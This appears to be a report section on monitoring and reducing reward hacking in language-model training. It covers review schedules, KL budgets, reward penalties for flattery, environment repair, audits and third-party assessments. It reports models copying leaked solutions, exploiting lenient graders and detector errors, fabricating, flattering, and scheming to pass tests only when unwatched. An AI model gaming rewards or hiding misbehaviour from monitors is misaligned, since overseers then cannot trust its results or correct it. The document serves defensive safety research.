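Developers can't review every output, so they have to decide which checkpoints and prompts to examine most closely. They can also limit the optimization pressure or correct the reward. Plotting how often a behaviour occurs against optimization pressure helps with all of these decisions, because the curve shows how much pressure it takes for the behaviour to become common.

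### Checks for each shape

When a behaviour becomes steadily more common as pressure increases, most cases come from the strongest optimization. Reviewers should concentrate on the last checkpoints of a run, the largest N in use, and prompts where the reward favours the behaviour. In the earlier example where only tampered outputs pass, a reviewer checking 100 outputs would find about 5 cases of tampering at N = 1 and about 96 at N = 64.

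If undesirable behaviour falls and then rises as optimization pressure increases, checks under light pressure miss the later rise. That rise comes from the outputs with the highest rewards, which reviewers can read before any training. In the flattery example, 2.5% of the base policy's outputs were the charming kind that earned a reward of 4. A random sample of 25 outputs would probably include at most one of these, but they would make up most of the 25 highest-scoring outputs in a sample of 1,000.

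When a behaviour appears suddenly, the most useful checks come before onset. In the earlier survival example, the earliest onset among ten runs was at step 100. If an eleventh run is no different from the others, it has a 1 in 11 chance of reaching onset even earlier, so frequent checks should begin well before step 100.

The right interval between checks depends on how fast the behaviour spreads. On the logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.05, hacking takes 59 steps to go from 5% of outputs to 50%. A check every 20 steps would fall within that period at least twice. Reviewing 60 outputs per check would give a 95% chance of finding a case when the rate is 5%, and would take only 1,200 reviews over 400 steps. But if the growth rate were 0.2, the same rise would take 15 steps and could happen between two checks. Developers should base the interval on the fastest growth in earlier runs. They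 also need a new forecast for each training recipe, since Deng and colleagues nearly doubled the time to onset just by reordering the training problems.

Checks need to continue after a behaviour declines if it could return, especially when the model rarely succeeds honestly. In Wu and Tang's experiments, hacking returned sooner when honest reward was scarce. The later hacks also took a different form, so the detector needs to recognize more than the original method. A short period with little hacking is weak evidence that the problem has gone, because an exploit that appears in one output in 10,000 and grows at a rate of 0.05 would reach only 1.5% after 100 steps, but 50% after 184.

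When the measured rate falls, developers need at least one measure that was not used in training, such as a second detector or the grader gap. They should not use this measure to choose between training recipes either, because selection can compromise a measure even if the reward never includes it. For example, a developer who tries 20 recipes and keeps the one with the fewest flagged outputs has in effect applied best-of-20 to the detector. If the reserved measure shows a problem, developers should fix the cause instead of training the model to score well on the measure.

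### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

Suppose a developer can review 3,000 outputs in total from the early, middle and late stages of a run, where a behaviour's true rates are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The table compares four ways to divide the reviews among the stages, assuming the reviews are accurate and the outputs are sampled at random.

| Early / middle / late reviews | Average number of cases found | Standard error of the overall rate | Chance of finding an early case |
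|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 111 | 0.33 points | 63% |
| 0 / 0 / 3,000 | 300 | no estimate possible | 0% |
| 220 / 692 / 2,088 | 216 | 0.26 points | 20% |
| 300 / 700 / 2,000 | 207 | 0.26 points | 26% |

Reviewing only late outputs finds nearly three times as many cases as splitting reviews equally. It is the right choice if the developer only needs to know how the final model behaves, but it can't show when the behaviour began. If the early rate were 5% instead of 0.1%, the developer would not learn that training had been reinforcing the behaviour from the start.

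The third row gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate, which is the average of the three stages, or 3.7%. If nᵢ is the number of reviews at a stage and pᵢ is the rate there, the variance of this estimate is

[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃] / 9.

For a fixed total number of reviews, the variance is smallest when each nᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). These square roots are 0.032, 0.099 and 0.300, so the three stages should get about 7%, 23% and 70% of the reviews. An equal split would need about 4,900 reviews to be as precise.

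This calculation uses the true rates, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The last row therefore gives every stage at least 300 reviews, enough for a 95% chance of finding a case at any stage where the rate is 1% or higher. The extra early reviews barely reduce precision, raising the standard error only from 0.262 to 0.263 points. Developers should put most reviews where they expect the behaviour to be common, but keep a minimum at every stage in case they are wrong.

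Even 300 early reviews would probably miss a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of outputs. A 95% chance of finding at least one case would take about 3,000 reviews, which is the entire budget. An automated detector could screen many more outputs, while people review those it flags and a random sample of the rest.

Counting cases also understates the value of finding the early ones. With a growth rate of 0.05, a behaviour takes 48 steps to go from 1% to 10%. A developer who finds it at 1% has those 48 steps to repair the reward before the behaviour becomes common.

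### Limiting the pressure

Stopping early makes sense when quality has stopped improving but undesirable behaviour is still becoming more common. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 600 steps against learned reward models and measured gold reward with two larger ones. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while proxy reward kept rising. With both rewards on the same scale, the share of the proxy gain that had no matching gold gain was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. Stopping at step 370 would have cut training by over a third with no measurable loss of quality.

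Without a gold reward model, a developer may struggle to recognize such a plateau. If people prefer a later checkpoint's answers 52% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires about 4,900 independent comparisons. Stopping early can also be harmful if the reward favours honest behaviour, because the rate of misbehaviour may still be falling when training ends.

A divergence budget limits the KL divergence from the base policy. Based on their square-root law, Aouad and colleagues recommend that the budget grow in line with ln(pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a prompt. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

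Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL (ln 10). Even that may be too much, because the policy used to prove that the gain is attainable depends on √M instead of M, which halves the increase to 1.15 nats. In best-of-N, KL grows roughly with ln N, so ten times the data would support about 3 to 10 times as many candidates.

The law is less reliable for setting the absolute size of the KL budget, so a developer should first measure where quality peaks with one dataset. If quality peaked at 6 nats with 30,000 comparisons, 7 to 8 nats would be a reasonable starting point for 300,000. The budget would apply only to the same optimization method, since reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-N for the same gain. Developers should also measure KL during the run to enforce the budget, because a penalty in the code may not restrain the policy as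 intended. Even an accurate limit can fail if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed.

Wang and colleagues provide some support for letting the optimization budget grow with the amount of data used to train the reward model. With best-of-64 sampling, the share of the proxy gain that was not matched by a gold gain was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for those trained on 20,000, and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

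Developers can also use soft best-of-N, which selects a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely, instead of always returning the top-scoring one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each action. When the scores were noisy, the share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 9.8% to 8.2%, and the share that completed the task safely rose from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single degree of randomness was best on both measures for every type of scoring error.

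### Correcting the reward

Less pressure reduces the effect of a tilted reward but leaves the tilt in place. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops optimization from making a behaviour more common. The correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every output that shows the behaviour. Each of these outputs then has a weight of e^(β(r − λ)) instead of e^(βr), so their average weight falls from m₁ to m₁e^(−βλ). The behaviour's rate stays the same if this equals m₀, the average weight of the other outputs. Solving for λ gives ln(m₁/m₀)/β. If m₁ is already below m₀, optimization reduces the behaviour without help, so the full formula is

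λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀)/β).

In the flattery example at β = 1, m₁ is 3.68 and m₀ is 2.72, so λ is about 0.30. Subtracting 0.30 points from the reward of every flattering output would keep flattery at 50% instead of letting it rise to 58%. At β = 0.5, the penalty is zero because flattery falls without one. At β = 2, the penalty is 1.51, and as β grows it approaches the difference in reward between charming flattery and a correction, which is 3. A developer who increases the optimization pressure therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

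Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that show the behaviour no more often than the base policy, the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one training would otherwise produce. It therefore preserves as much of training's other effects as possible. The penalty limits how often the model flatters, but it doesn't change how much of that flattery is charming. At β = 1, charming outputs make up 74% of all flattery with or without the penalty, compared with 5% in the base policy.

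The penalty depends on a detector that can recognize the behaviour during training. Suppose β = 2 and the detector misses one flattering output in ten at random but never flags a corrective output. The missed outputs keep their full reward, so flattery would rise to 75% even with the penalty of 1.51, while the rate measured by the detector would fall from 45% to 23%. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any practical detector would be noisy and that a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

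Shapira and colleagues also derive a simpler version, with one penalty for all prompts in which the user states a false belief. This would take less computation than calculating a penalty for every prompt and might work better on new prompts. However, it only prevents average sycophancy from increasing, so sycophancy could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. They have not tested the smallest penalty in training, although they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.

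Penalizing the behaviour itself can be much easier than penalizing the harm it causes. *PROVE* (2026) studies agents that can accept a partner's work without evidence. The partner is right 87% of the time, so accepting its work usually benefits the agent. A penalty that applies only when acceptance causes harm would have to exceed about 11 on the game's reward scale to discourage accepting work without evidence. The required penalty grows without limit as the partner's accuracy approaches 100%, because harm becomes rarer. *PROVE* instead bases the reward on whether agents followed the rule about evidence.

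Before correcting a reward, developers need to find out which behaviours it favours. Wang and colleagues compared two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. They trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each reward model, then asked the policies questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen policy invented details in 83% of its answers and the Llama policy in 95%. Training against the Qwen reward model raised these rates to 97% and 100%, while training against the Llama reward model lowered them to 17% and 30%.

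The Llama reward model looks much safer on this test alone, but it also favoured answers that avoided the question. The policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before training. A developer who monitored only fabrication would have recorded a large improvement while the models stopped answering most of these questions.

Reward tilt predicted some of these changes. On answers from before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, and fabrication increased during training. Both reward models gave similar scores to answers that followed a user's mistake and answers that did not, and sycophancy hardly changed. But the Llama reward model showed no tilt on the Qwen policy's fabrications before training, and clearly favoured avoidance only on the trained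 policy's answers. Developers therefore need to remeasure tilt as the policy changes.

General-purpose corrections did worse and reduced quality. With no correction, language-model judges preferred the trained model's answers to those from before training in 66.6% of comparisons. That fell to 60.4% with a length penalty and 61.4% with a reward that took the lower of two reward models' scores.

### Repairing environments

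When tests provide the reward, correcting the reward often means repairing the task or the software around it. In one early run of *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on several kinds of task, agents copied reference solutions that the environment had left exposed. They did this in 12.3% of all attempts at one set of programming tasks and in 42.8% of attempts that earned a reward. If every copied solution earned a reward, about 29% of attempts were rewarded, but only about 16% earned the reward without copying. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

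In the same project, a lenient language-model grader contributed to repeated collapses in reward on another set of tasks. After the researchers made the checks stricter and gave no reward for invalid tool calls, training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. They made several changes at once, so it is unclear which one mattered most.

Repairing environments before training may not be enough, so developers should keep checking them during training, when more capable agents reveal flaws that earlier audits missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which researchers audited the environments before launch and still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during training. Some public environments had leaked answers or the names of hidden tests. Others contained tasks that nobody could complete properly, including 982 that lacked a program they needed. Broken tasks can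 be as harmful as leaks, because when honest work can't earn any reward, training can reinforce only hacks.

### Audits as part of the reward

Wang and colleagues also tested audits that directly affect training. They selected outputs at random and replaced each one's proxy reward with its gold reward, then subtracted a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. To compare frequent audits with small fines against rare audits with large fines, they kept the audit probability times the fine at 1, so a fine of 5 went with a 20% chance of an audit and a fine of 50 with a 2% chance.

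Without audits, the judges preferred the final model's answers to the original model's in 66.6% of comparisons. This rose to 67.2% at a 2% audit rate and 71.4% at a 20% rate. Across the levels tested, each tenfold increase in audit frequency added about 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because a rare but very large penalty can dominate a training update.

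More frequent audits also take more work. Each run generated about 307,000 outputs, so auditing 2% took about 6,000 checks and auditing 20% took about 61,000. Auditing 5%, or about 15,000 outputs, already gave a win rate of 70.8%, and auditing 20% added less than a point. A moderate frequency gave the best balance between win rate and checking effort in this experiment, although three runs at each frequency are too few to identify the best one precisely.

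The researchers then targeted audits at outputs that one reward model scored much higher than another did. The win rate rose to 73.1%, but the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. The researchers had set the cut-off to select 5% of outputs, but as the policy changed during training, it selected 8.2%, which increased the number of audits. There was also weak evidence that outputs had begun to collect just below the cut-off. Random audits avoid both problems, so developers should keep some even when they target most of their checks.

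An audit that affects the reward can no longer serve as the measure kept separate from training. Wang and colleagues had used gold reward in training, so they measured the results mainly with separate judges.

### Disagreements about where to intervene

Some commentators think developers should use less reinforcement learning, or at least avoid tasks that a model almost always fails. Simple arithmetic supports the second suggestion. Suppose that 1% of outputs are hacks that always pass. Hacks then make up 39% of rewarded outputs if honest attempts pass one time in 64, but only 4% if honest attempts pass one time in four.

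However, a model may learn less from each easy task and need more training to reach the same ability, which could cancel out the benefit. Putting easy tasks first may not help either, since hacking started earlier with that order than with many others in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Jagadeesh and colleagues improved behaviour by rewarding beneficial traits, without reducing the amount of reinforcement learning. The case for less training is therefore strongest when developers can't repair the reward.

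Other researchers would keep the training but fix its rewards and environments. This removes the reason a behaviour spreads, but it works only for flaws that someone has found. It may also fail to change reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against misbehaviour might only teach a model more about what the grader rewards. They therefore recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as testing finished models. They also cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without acting to please it, but such awareness is a reason to look more closely.

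Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outside organizations should do some of this work. Its main concern is scheming. A scheming model could pass its final tests if researchers could not understand its reasoning and it misbehaved only when it was unlikely to be caught. An earlier checkpoint might be less careful or easier to understand, so warning signs could appear midway through a run and disappear by the end. Apollo Research considers this likely but is very uncertain, and notes that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice. Apollo Research plans to offer these assessments itself.

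The proposal gives assessors three levels of access: testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting the training data and environments, and reviewing how the developer responded to warning signs. The third level addresses a version of the selection problem described earlier. Each change to a training run may be reasonable, but if a developer keeps changing the run until the warning signs disappear, the process as a whole optimizes against those signs. Testing checkpoints is the easiest to start with because it can happen alongside training without delaying a release. Deeper inspections would expose valuable trade secrets.

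OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring system combines probes of internal activations, a model that reviews activity, automated investigations and human responders. Covering every run meets the minimum in the audit example, but the protection still depends on how many cases the monitors catch.

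In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Because the review tests the measures themselves, it could reveal improvements that are only apparent, but it is narrower than a review of a whole training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

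OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a combination of fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers search for failures. With several methods, a problem that one misses is more likely to be caught by another, provided that OpenAI doesn't train or select models on all of them. That same month, some critics argued that better checks and repairs will not be enough and that developers need to change reward optimization itself.
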